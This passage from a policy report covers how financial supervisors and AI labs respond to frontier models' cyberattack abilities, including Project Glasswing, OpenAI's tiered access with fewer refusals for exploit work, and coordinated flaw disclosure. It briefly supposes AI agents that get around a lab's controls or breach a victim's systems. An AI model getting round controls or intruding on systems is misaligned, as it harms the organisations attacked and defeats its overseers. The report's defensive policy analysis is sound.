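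Three days later, Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives, a ministry spokesperson confirmed. OSFI, the bank supervisor, then issued a bulletin naming Mythos and pointing firms to three of its existing guidelines, on technology risk, operational resilience and suppliers, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

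In Britain, an industry group convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April and declared the sector "prepared" (Bloomberg, *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026). A month later the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said British banks still lacked access to Mythos (Reuters, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, 2026), so the group can't have based its assessment on testing the model against their systems.

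On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a more urgent joint statement. They judged that frontier models were already better at cyberattacks than a skilled practitioner, as well as faster and cheaper. They wanted boards to understand the risk. They also wanted firms to find and fix flaws faster, replace systems that no longer receive patches, check their suppliers and open-source software, and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

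According to a footnote to the text on the FCA's website, the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations". It still has some force, because British firms already have to follow rules on operational resilience and now know how the authorities think those rules apply to frontier AI. But it contains no deadlines or numbers, so it would be hard to prove that a bank had failed to do what the authorities wanted.

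### The briefing that Bailey requested

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which includes finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. The FSB coordinates its members' work and recommends policies, but it can't order banks to act. By mid-April it was collecting what its members knew about Mythos. Tiff Macklem, who runs the Bank of Canada and leads the FSB's committee for monitoring risks, promised to share this "so that everybody is working with the right information", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

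In mid-May a Financial Times article, reprinted by The Irish Times, reported that Anthropic had agreed to brief FSB members on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. Two unnamed people said Bailey had asked for the briefing. The FSB and Anthropic declined to comment. Two days later an FSB official would say only that the organisation welcomed contact with AI developers (Figueiredo and Gerace, 2026, *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement*).

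There seems to be no public confirmation that the briefing took place. The FSB's members met in London on 1 June, an obvious occasion for it. The FSB (2026) reported that they discussed powerful new AI models and worried that rushed or careless patching could add to the problems, but it did not mention Anthropic. The company may have briefed them privately, at that meeting or another. Outsiders can't tell what the members learned or whether they all learned the same things.

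Bailey set out his own views in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August, which the FSB published three days later. He called cyber risk the most immediate danger from frontier AI and wrote that many jurisdictions lack "the protocols in place" to manage the development and release of these models (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). He wanted governments to make safe release a global priority. He thought financial firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines (Regulation Tomorrow, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026).

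Supervisors can enforce Bailey's advice to firms. His request about model release is harder to act on, because bank supervisors have no power over labs and most G20 countries have no leading lab to regulate. The FSB (2026) was still "looking at what steps it can take" almost five months after the meeting at the US Treasury.

### From a technical finding to supervisory action

A supervisor can't forward a lab's technical report to banks and expect much to change. Somebody has to work out what the finding means for a payment system and then what each firm should do. Suppose a lab reports that its model can break into company networks through a popular remote-access product, and that other developers will probably have a similar model in six months. A supervisor could take six steps:

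1. Write a scenario. Attackers enter four banks that use the product on the same day, and payments stop for two days.
2. Ask every bank whether it uses the product, which services depend on it and how long the last urgent patch took to install.
3. Set deadlines. A bank that took a month last time might have eight weeks to show that it can install an urgent patch in three days.
4. Make banks practise recovery, for example by rebuilding a payment system from clean copies of its software and data.
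5. Run a stress test across the sector, to find out whether the other banks could cope with the extra payments and withdrawals.
6. Inspect the shared suppliers that run the product for banks, where the law allows it.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, warned that the time between a first attack on a flaw and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. A bank can use this warning in a scenario by comparing that time with how long it takes to install a patch. If it needs ten days, it will also need a way to disconnect the system or watch it closely in the meantime.

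By October, the three American supervisors were asking banks of all sizes, in writing and in conversation, how they control AI, according to OKdiario's *El BCE aumenta la presión sobre los bancos* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. One source told Reuters that euro-area supervisors want banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to show that they can shut down and restart their systems in an orderly way.

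Banks' answers could help an attacker. American Banker's *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* lists network diagrams and the results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, among the records that banks least want to lose. American supervisors agreed in July to handle such material more securely when reviewing it, for example by reading it at the bank instead of copying it to their own systems.

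The ECB has set the clearest deadline. On 7 July it wrote to the chief executives of the roughly 110 banks it supervises directly and gave them until 31 October to submit action plans. It wanted faster patching, better detection using AI tools, closer supervision of suppliers, and stronger backups and recovery. The letter also covers the European units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026).

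The deadline, almost seven months after the Treasury meeting in Washington, was for plans rather than finished repairs. But the ECB (2026) told banks to take "immediate and proactive measures", so they could not wait until October to act. The ECB will discuss each plan with the bank concerned and compare the plans to find common weaknesses, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

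The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up banks' specialists. The banking lobby AFME (2026) wanted other work delayed too, including on-site inspections and penetration tests, arguing that it takes up the time of the same people who have to fix the flaws. This is a good reason to delay a questionnaire but a weaker one to delay a penetration test, which is one of the few ways to find out whether the repairs work.

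Supervisors can also push banks to patch too quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each urgent patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage. A bank that installs 20 of them in a month then has about a 10% chance of at least one outage. If AI models find so many flaws that the bank has to install 200, the chance rises to 63%. Supervisors should therefore ask how a bank tests its patches as well as how fast it installs them.

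British authorities are encouraging large banks to consider backup systems completely separate from their main technology. Such systems are expensive, and the authorities don't plan to require them. Members of the Bank of England's consortium noted that stress tests of how trouble spreads might need several firms to take part, and suggested war games. No authority appears to have announced a sector-wide stress test based on what Mythos can do. Without one, supervisors may not know what would happen if twenty banks needed the same supplier's engineers on the same day, even if they know how each bank would recover alone.

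The ECB has so far dealt with technology suppliers mostly through the banks. It wants banks to identify the outside software they rely on, get assurances from suppliers and review how their contracts handle changes to systems, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). A small bank has little leverage over a large cloud company, but the European Banking Authority can help because it now has the power to supervise key technology suppliers to EU banks.

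In November the ECB reported that it had found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). These results come from the ECB's regular review of banks, so they don't measure how well banks responded to the July letter.

### What each authority has required

| Authority | Main action in 2026 | New requirement for banks |
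|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warned the heads of the largest banks in April | None announced at the meeting |
| US bank supervisors | Questioned banks of all sizes by October | Answer the questions; no formal expectations as of late May |
| UK authorities | Joint statement in May | None; existing resilience rules apply |
| OSFI, Canada | Bulletin in April, updated in July | None identified; the bulletin relies on existing guidelines |
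| ECB | Letter in July | Submit an action plan by 31 October |
| FSB | Letter in August and guidance in October | None; its guidance is not binding |

The American entry is based partly on *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026), which contrasts the ECB's pressure on banks with the lack of formal expectations in the US. An examiner's question can still change what a bank does, because the bank knows a bad answer may lead to a bad rating.

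The FSB's guidance of 15 October mostly addresses a different danger, the risks financial firms take on through their own use of AI. It sets out twelve practices, four on company-wide governance and eight on managing the risks of each use, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). After consulting on a June draft, the FSB strengthened its advice on AI agents. Under the guidance, firms should decide in advance when an agent must ask a person for approval, and the riskiest uses need closer human oversight. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports.

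According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB did not develop the draft practices to deal with the risks of frontier models, although some of the practices would help. A bank could therefore follow all twelve and still be slow to patch a flaw that an attacker finds with a model like Mythos. The guidance is more useful when a lab discovers that its own agents get around controls, since a bank may be running similar agents.

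### What a useful briefing contains

A supervisor needs five things from a lab. The examples in the table continue the case of the remote-access product.

| Item | Example | What the supervisor can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Affected systems | One remote-access product and older systems that no longer get patches | Which banks and suppliers to question |
| Skill an attacker needs | Ordinary IT skills, where the same attack used to take a team of experts | Whether to expect a few attacks or many |
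| Time to wider availability | Probably six months, possibly three | How soon banks must be ready |
| Confidence | The model succeeded in seven of ten trials on replica networks, but nobody tried it on a bank | Whether to act now or ask for another test first |
| Requested action | Check that banks can install the coming patch within three days | Whether it has the power and staff to do so |

Anthropic's public statements in April covered this list only partly. Anthropic described the affected systems as "every major operating system and web browser", which doesn't help a supervisor choose which bank to visit first. None of the published examples was specifically about financial institutions, although in one, a malicious website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Anthropic said only that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread. These gaps may partly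 explain why the requests in the British statement and the ECB's letter are mostly for better security in general.

Anthropic later announced that its AI systems had discovered an algorithm relevant to the mathematics behind two encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It described the result as theoretical and said it posed no immediate risk. By early December the ECB was preparing a letter asking the largest banks to upgrade their encryption faster and report on their progress, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT's *ЕЦБ призовава банките да ускорят мерките за киберсигурност*, which cites the Financial Times.

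A supervisor deciding how quickly banks should move to the new encryption needs the lab's best guess about when the result could matter in practice, even if it is a wide range. International regulators had set 2035 as the deadline for the financial sector's move, and in a survey of 85 EU banks only 8% had a plan for it. Boston Consulting Group estimates that a hurried move would cost banks worldwide up to $25 billion, against about $12 billion for a smoother one.

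Supervisors don't need the code for an attack, the exact location of an unpatched flaw, the jailbreak that exposed an ability, or the way the lab trained its model. They rarely need the names of the lab's customers. Leaving out these details makes it easier to brief bank examiners, who may not have security clearance. If a finding concerns a particular bank, the lab should tell that bank and its supervisor rather than a wider group of officials, since the news could move markets.

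### Unequal access between countries

About 40 organisations, mostly American, received Mythos in the spring, and Anthropic agreed to a White House request not to distribute it more widely, according to the Financial Times. Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to let British banks try it but that there seemed to be a political obstacle. Some European regulators felt "left in the dark" because most of them could not test the model to judge how dangerous it was, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*.

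Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, praised Anthropic in April as a responsible company but said no framework existed to govern models like its own. She later warned that Europe depends on a few models from the United States and China and could lose access to them through export controls. US restrictions in June had already abruptly cut Europe off from two of Anthropic's models. When the ECB told banks to strengthen their defences in July, access limits still kept euro-area banks from using some of the most capable models, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026).

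ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) criticises the ECB for pressing banks to defend themselves when it can't get them the best tool, the AI model Mythos. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, gives banks no right to use it. But the ECB's main demands, such as faster patching, separate backups and checks on suppliers, don't require Mythos. A bank that can't install a patch within a month would gain little from a model that finds many more flaws.

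International Monetary Fund (IMF) officials wrote in May that poorer countries often have tighter resources and may be "disproportionately exposed" to attackers looking for weak defences. The IMF recommends closer international cooperation. Bailey wrote in his letter that differences between countries' laws and defences "may themselves become a source of vulnerability" (quoted in Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). For example, an attacker might enter a poorly defended bank in one country and use it to send fraudulent payments to a well-defended bank in another.

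Japan's largest banks had received Mythos by May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*, while British and euro-area banks were still asking for it. This suggests that a country's access depended more on its dealings with Anthropic and Washington than on its exposure to attack. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has focused publicly on how banks use AI rather than on who should get the most dangerous models. Its deputy managing director, Ho Hern Shin, leads the FSB's work on AI adoption and said in June that the practices should help firms use AI responsibly while the technology changes rapidly, according to the FSB (2026).

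The American government has a reasonable case for keeping the list of organisations with access to Mythos short, because each additional one could misuse the model or lose control of it. The case for withholding findings is much weaker. When a large American firm uses Mythos to find a flaw in a common operating system, the patch protects a bank in Nairobi as well as one in New York. A supervisor in Nairobi could press local banks to install it without access to the model. Banks that write their own software are worse off, since nobody else will look for the flaws in it. A trusted authority could run the model for them, and some supervisors have asked for something like this.

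### One international briefing or many national ones

A lab can reach many authorities efficiently through the FSB. Anthropic was flooded with requests from around the world, and one session could have answered many of them. Members would hear the same warning at the same time, so a country's access would not depend on its relations with Washington. The FSB also has regional groups that reach about 70 other jurisdictions, including some that the IMF is worried about.

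However, a lab will probably share less with a large group. The FSB's members include China and Saudi Arabia, and an American lab may not want, or may not be allowed, to give every member details of a cyber capability. At the same illustrative 1% risk per recipient as before, telling 24 jurisdictions would carry about a 21% chance of a leak, and more if several institutions represented each one.

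National briefings can start sooner and go into more detail. The American meeting took place in the week of the Mythos launch, and the officials who called it could follow up with the banks they supervise. However, authorities without a lab on their territory have to wait for an invitation. Anthropic agreed to give high-level briefings to some foreign organisations, including the European Commission, but a bank supervisor would still have to get the information from the Commission.

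Before Mythos, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the finance ministers of seven large economies, had encouraged financial authorities to work closely with AI developers. But its October 2025 statement set no expectations and created no procedure for urgent warnings. When such a warning became necessary six months later, Bailey reportedly had to ask Anthropic for a briefing himself.

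A lab could combine the two methods by giving its own government and the most exposed countries a detailed briefing and, on the same day, sending the FSB a one-page warning for all its members. The page would cover the five items in general terms and name an official supervisors could call. The FSB would need to agree in advance on who receives the page and how quickly, and the American government would have to confirm that its secret testing framework allows labs to send it.

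## Passing software flaws and defensive tools to banks and other critical firms

A supervisor can order a bank to install urgent patches within three days, but for most of the bank's software, only the maker can write them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders models that are very good at finding flaws, and some software makers soon received reports faster than they could handle them. The US government set up Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse required by Executive Order 14409, partly to sort these reports.

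### How coordinated disclosure works

The steps below combine CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* with the procedure in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May progress report on the company's programme for using Mythos to find software flaws.

1. Validate the flaw. Someone reproduces it, judges how serious it is and checks that nobody has already reported or fixed it.
2. Tell the maker, in enough detail for its engineers to see the problem for themselves.
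3. Agree a delay. Anthropic normally publishes 90 days after discovering a flaw, or about 45 days after the patch if the maker finishes one sooner.
4. Fix the flaw. Serious flaws found by Mythos take two weeks to patch on average.
5. Distribute the patch, and leave users time to test and install it.
6. Publish the details. CISA tries to do this at the same moment as the maker and the finder, so that users get one clear set of instructions.

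The delay before publishing a flaw can be shortened if attackers are already using it, because waiting another two months would protect nobody. If a vendor doesn't respond or won't set a reasonable date for a fix, CISA may also publish 45 days after first trying to contact it, even without a patch, which gives slow vendors a reason to hurry.

A software maker usually hears about a flaw before the banks that run the software, because one patch protects all of them and each bank told early adds to the risk of a leak. A bank hears first about flaws in software it wrote itself.

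A bank needs an interim warning when it can do something useful before the patch arrives and keeping the flaw secret no longer protects it. Secrecy stops protecting the bank when attackers have started using the flaw, when details have leaked, or when the maker has abandoned the product and no patch will come. The warning should name the product, recommend an action and give the expected date of any patch, without explaining how the flaw works.

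The two PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026 could let an attacker take over a web server running PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by WIRED, says that researchers at the security firm Calif found the flaws and built working attacks in early August. They relied partly on their own expertise and partly on AI tools supplied through an OpenAI programme. PHP's maintainers planned to release the patch on 21 October, roughly eleven weeks after the researchers found the flaws.

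The flaws did not stay secret that long. On 20 October someone posted their reference numbers and the affected versions on a public forum, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Amazon later found that somebody had tried to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy servers as early as 17 October, but it could not tell how the attacker had learned of them (Richter, 2026, *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*).

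Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the EU's emergency response team, CERT-EU, then told organisations to prepare to patch immediately. CERT-EU added that those that could not should consider disconnecting affected systems from public networks. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis shut down its public data website, and British officials took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. If the agencies had sent the same warning on 10 October, they might have pointed attackers to PHP while no defender had a patch. By 20 October the leak had already done that, so the warning added very little risk.

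Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by that evening. But on 23 October the security firm CrowdStrike said it had not seen a successful attack. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*, CrowdStrike explained that an attacker had to adapt the code to each target's version of PHP and other software. It is therefore hard to tell how far the early warnings explain why no successful attacks had been seen. On 26 October, CISA gave civilian federal agencies three days to install the patch and check for intruders.

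### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything comparable. The project had about 50 partners by late May. Quartz (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorgan among them. Most of these companies make or run technology that other firms depend on, while JPMorgan mainly uses it.

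Partners had to use the model for defence. Anthropic's May report does not give the terms of their contracts, but the partners could evidently publish some results, since Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks both credited Mythos with finding flaws in their products. Anthropic published totals and a few examples, and promised more detail once users had widely installed the patches.

The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in about the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model helped it find in a previous version. One partner bank used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, so the model can also be useful to a bank that has no code to check.

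Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. The table shows what had happened by 22 May to the flaws that Mythos rated high or critical.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Judged to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
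| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports without checking them, because the maintainers had asked for them. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they had no time to write so many patches. They were also dealing with many worthless AI-generated bug reports from other people.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier found it suspicious that software makers had patched so few of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release details. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that the company "just says 'trust us'". Anthropic had said that many flaws were still within their 90 days, that makers sometimes issue a patch without announcing it, and that maintainers were overloaded. All three explanations are plausible, and withholding the details of an unpatched flaw is normal practice.

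The first explanation has since weakened. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger. It listed 2,736 of the 26,153 findings, of all severities, that the company claimed. Maintainers had fixed 202 of the listed findings, and another 2,096 were with maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger's 202.

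Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91% of the findings it has checked are real, because the ledger has more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. That comparison proves little, since the 247 entries are 9% of the ledger, about what one would expect if 91% were real. However, most entries are still unresolved, so Anthropic may have to withdraw more.

Garrity's finding about severity is more important for a bank. Of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about which flaws matter most, so he has a commercial interest in this result, but anyone can check it against the ledger.

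Anthropic reportedly agreed in the spring to the White House's request to limit distribution, but the programme has since grown. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement, says the programme added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with a focus on power, water, health care and communications. These organisations are much closer to the firms that would suffer in an attack. A firm that builds its patching around one such model still needs a fallback, because export controls in June took Anthropic's newest models offline for weeks.

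### OpenAI's access tiers

OpenAI takes applications instead of relying on a fixed group of partners. Its programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary use.

| Tier | Who can have it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Code review, patching and similar work with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several general models, for defensive work such as analysing malware or testing a patch |
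| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the strongest general models, for authorised break-in tests and building exploits |

An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid account, pass an identity check and use a physical security key to sign in. Organisations may have to describe their security team and their planned work. Red requires stronger checks, and GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, needs further approval. OpenAI can still turn down an applicant that meets every formal requirement, and a large contract does not guarantee access.

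Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell or pass on their access. A contractor could therefore use Daybreak to test a small bank's network at the bank's request, but could not let the bank's staff use the contractor's account. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for security companies that want to build its models into their products. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* mentions Cloudflare and Cisco as examples.

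The tiers let OpenAI admit more people than it could to a single programme built around its most dangerous model. For example, a bank employee checking whether a patch works does not need a model that writes attacks. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction with a verification scheme for security professionals and a code-scanning tool for business customers. In the tool's first three weeks, customers used it with an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is far more than the 75 serious open-source flaws patched by then, probably because companies could fix their own code without waiting for a volunteer.

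One of OpenAI's criteria, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", could work against small firms, because a browser maker can demonstrate it much more easily than a community bank. OpenAI's guide to the programme gives no figures for how many firms OpenAI has approved or refused, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

### Gold Eagle and FS-ISAC

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury manages it with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon.

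Vulnerability reports enter through VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software helps check the reports and remove duplicates, and those that meet the standard for coordinated disclosure become cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. A team of engineers from government and industry then decides which flaws to fix first, a senior official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

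The launch announcement does not explain how the team ranks flaws. Ideally, the team would combine what the software maker knows about the flaw with what the government knows about attackers' plans and who uses the product. A moderate flaw in software that runs half the country's water plants may deserve attention before a critical one in a little-used program.

It is also unclear what a bank will receive. The White House (2026) promised defenders "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information", but at launch officials were still building a way to share details of flaws without leaking them. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) says the Treasury's public statements suggest an early emphasis on financial institutions.

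After a month, Cybersecurity Dive found that the clearinghouse's value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, said the institute's coordination centre lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. She urged officials to record a baseline so that people could tell whether the programme had helped. She also doubted that the Treasury should manage the programme, because researchers and software makers have trusted the coordination centre for decades and have working relationships with CISA, but have no such trust or relationships with the Treasury.

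Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the clearinghouse and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead. But Moussouris thought a body that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would have real value if it were run well. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, considered the worry about false reports a bit outdated, because firms had become better at using models like Mythos. He thought government was most useful for telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Chainguard, IBM and the Linux Foundation have their own coordination projects, so some of these critics have a stake in how large Gold Eagle becomes.

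For legal reasons, firms may hesitate to report flaws. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law that gives companies some protection when they share cyber threat information. Congress had authorised those protections only until 30 September 2026, and the senior official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". A bank's lawyers should check whether the protections still apply before the bank sends the government a flaw that has no patch.

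The financial sector already exchanges warnings through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit that financial firms founded in 1999. Members tell one another about attacks they have seen, for example by sharing the address of a fake login page or a sample of malware. They label each item to show how widely recipients may share it.

| | Gold Eagle | FS-ISAC |
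|---|---|---|
| Managed by | US Treasury | Non-profit with member firms |
| Main material | Software flaws, often without a patch | Attacks, attackers' methods and warnings |
| Main contributors | Researchers, companies and agencies | Financial firms |
| Benefit to a bank | Better and faster patches | News of what attackers are doing to other banks |

Gold Eagle and FS-ISAC could help each other. Gold Eagle may know that a patch is coming for a popular payment program, while FS-ISAC can reach the security staff of the banks that use it. If several FS-ISAC members then report attempts to exploit the flaw, Gold Eagle has good reason to give it higher priority. Most members need only a short warning until the patch is out.

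Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, asked why the government did not give more resources to existing information-sharing bodies. This is a good objection to a second warning system for banks, but it is less convincing for sorting thousands of unpatched flaws, which requires staff who can test code and negotiate with software makers in every industry.

### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

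Even an accurate report doesn't protect a firm that has no time to act on it. In an invented example, a payment processor receives 100 confirmed flaws a week for four weeks and can fix 30 a week. After four weeks it has fixed 120 of the 400 flaws. Fixing the remaining 280 takes about 9.3 more weeks (280 ÷ 30), if no new ones arrive.

Ranking changes which flaws are in the queue but can't shorten it. Suppose 20 of each week's 100 flaws are in systems anyone can reach from the internet and 80 are in internal systems. The table shows what is still open after four weeks.

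| Order of repair | Internet-facing flaws open | Internal flaws open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 56 | 224 | 280 |
| Internet-facing first | 0 | 280 | 280 |

If an attacker has a 1% chance each week of exploiting any given internet-facing flaw and a 0.05% chance of exploiting any given internal one, the first queue leads to 0.67 expected break-ins a week and the second to 0.14. The processor has cut expected break-ins by almost four-fifths without fixing any more flaws.

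Ranking by exposure helps less when more flaws are exposed than the firm can fix. If 40 of each week's 100 were internet-facing, the firm would still have 40 of them open after four weeks, even if it fixed only those. It would then have to disconnect some systems or put a filter in front of them. It could also hire help. Doubling its capacity to 60 fixes a week would leave 160 flaws open after four weeks instead of 280, and the firm could clear those in under three more weeks.

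A severity score alone is a poor way to choose which flaws to fix. If the processor's flaws followed the pattern in Anthropic's ledger, Claude would rate about 366 of the 400 high or critical. The maintainers would rate about 205 that high, still far more than the 120 the firm can fix. The firm also has to use what it knows about its own network, such as which systems face the internet and which move money.

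Evidence of real attacks should also move a flaw up the list. CISA's directive for federal agencies ranks updates by risk, and for PHP the agency advised patching internet-facing systems first. Internal flaws still need timely repair, because someone who enters with a stolen password can use them to reach the payment records. In the example, the firm can make 20 of its 30 weekly repairs on exposed systems and the other ten on the most important internal ones.

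The number of flaws probably overstates the work of fixing them, because one update often fixes several. But a single update to an old payment system may take weeks to test. Supervisors who want to know whether a bank can keep up should therefore ask how many urgent updates it can test and install in a week.

### Small banks, utilities and hospitals

For PHP2Shell, CISA told organisations to begin by finding every copy of PHP they had. PHP is often part of another product, so a hospital may run it without knowing. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that CISA also told organisations to patch immediately, or to take the system offline if they could not.

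This advice is reasonable for a museum's website, but a hospital that takes its patient records offline may put patients in danger, and a utility may be unable to restart its controls quickly. Claroty, which sells security products for industrial equipment, expects operators that can't tolerate downtime to keep relying on other protections, such as blocking connections to the vulnerable machine from everywhere except one supervised computer. These operators need to know which protections will work, so a warning that only tells them to install a patch is of little use.

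Many organisations could not simply install the PHP patch. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. Upgrading can break old applications, and a small hospital may have nobody who can repair them.

The best help for such an institution is often protection that requires no work from its staff. Cloudflare switched on filters against PHP2Shell about nine hours before the public announcement, including for customers on its free plan. A clinic whose website used the service got some protection even if its staff did nothing. Filters don't catch every attack or protect websites that aren't behind them, but this probably did more for small organisations than sending each of them a technical report would have.

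Cloud providers, payroll companies and the firms that run software for community banks could fill the same role. Each contract should specify who installs urgent patches, how quickly, and who tells the customer when they are installed. Otherwise the bank may assume its supplier has patched a system while the supplier waits for the bank's permission.

The people who write the patches may need help even more urgently. PHP's team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware. The team had known about the underlying problem for two years but did not see it as an immediate danger. A researcher at the security firm Wiz told WIRED that no attacker could have used it, "at least, not a human one". Anthropic has begun working with an open-source security foundation to help maintainers process reports. A few more paid maintainers could protect thousands of hospitals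 and small banks that will never have a security team.

Small firms also have findings to contribute but may be afraid to share them. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, argues in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies need clearer protection from legal and regulatory trouble when they report a flaw voluntarily. A water utility with six employees may not report a flaw because, unlike a large bank, it has no lawyers to assess the risk.

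### Does early access favour large firms?

Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos safely to the public. It also argues that giving Mythos to the companies behind widely used software protects everyone who uses that software. This argument is convincing for a partner like Mozilla, since all Firefox users get the same update, whether or not they have heard of Glasswing. It is much less convincing for a bank that uses the model to check its own private code, because that benefits the bank's customers but not those of smaller banks.

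Critics can also argue that early access gives large firms a commercial advantage. A security company with Mythos may win customers from one without it, and a large bank can advertise that it has used the best available tool. Defenders of selective access reply that releasing the model to everyone would also give it to criminals, which would hurt small firms most because they are the slowest to patch. This is a good answer as long as the restricted model is better than what criminals can get.

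Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, keeping it from the public achieves little, but small firms also lose little by not having access. There is some evidence against him. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, although these test more than finding flaws. Anthropic accepts that generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, so a small software company could start with one of those while it waits for a stronger model.

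Large firms also gain an advantage when they learn of a flaw in shared software before the public does, because they can protect their own systems while everyone else remains exposed. Makers can fairly reply that telling everyone would also tell attackers. But the Cloudflare case suggests it would be sensible to require a company warned early to protect its smallest customers at the same time as its largest.

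Labs could write similar conditions into their access agreements. A partner that finds a flaw in someone else's software would have to report it to the maker promptly, and could not use the flaw to sell its own products before a patch exists. Labs could also reserve places for companies that run systems for many small banks or hospitals, and publish how many of their partners are small or serve small firms. Large partners might object to the extra obligations, but they would get a tool their competitors can't buy.

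## Warning organisations that have been attacked or breached

An organisation that installs a patch may not know that an intruder got in beforehand. A lab sometimes knows, because the intruder used its model or was one of its own AI agents. The lab then needs to warn the victim directly, although none of the American state laws described earlier requires it to. In the Australian case below, the victim had noticed nothing for almost three months.

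### How to warn a victim

The lab should first stop the attack, by closing the customer's account or shutting down the agent. It can then take six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. Staff should save the model's transcripts, commands and network records before routine deletion removes them. If an agent copied the victim's files, the lab should lock them away and ask the victim what to do with them.
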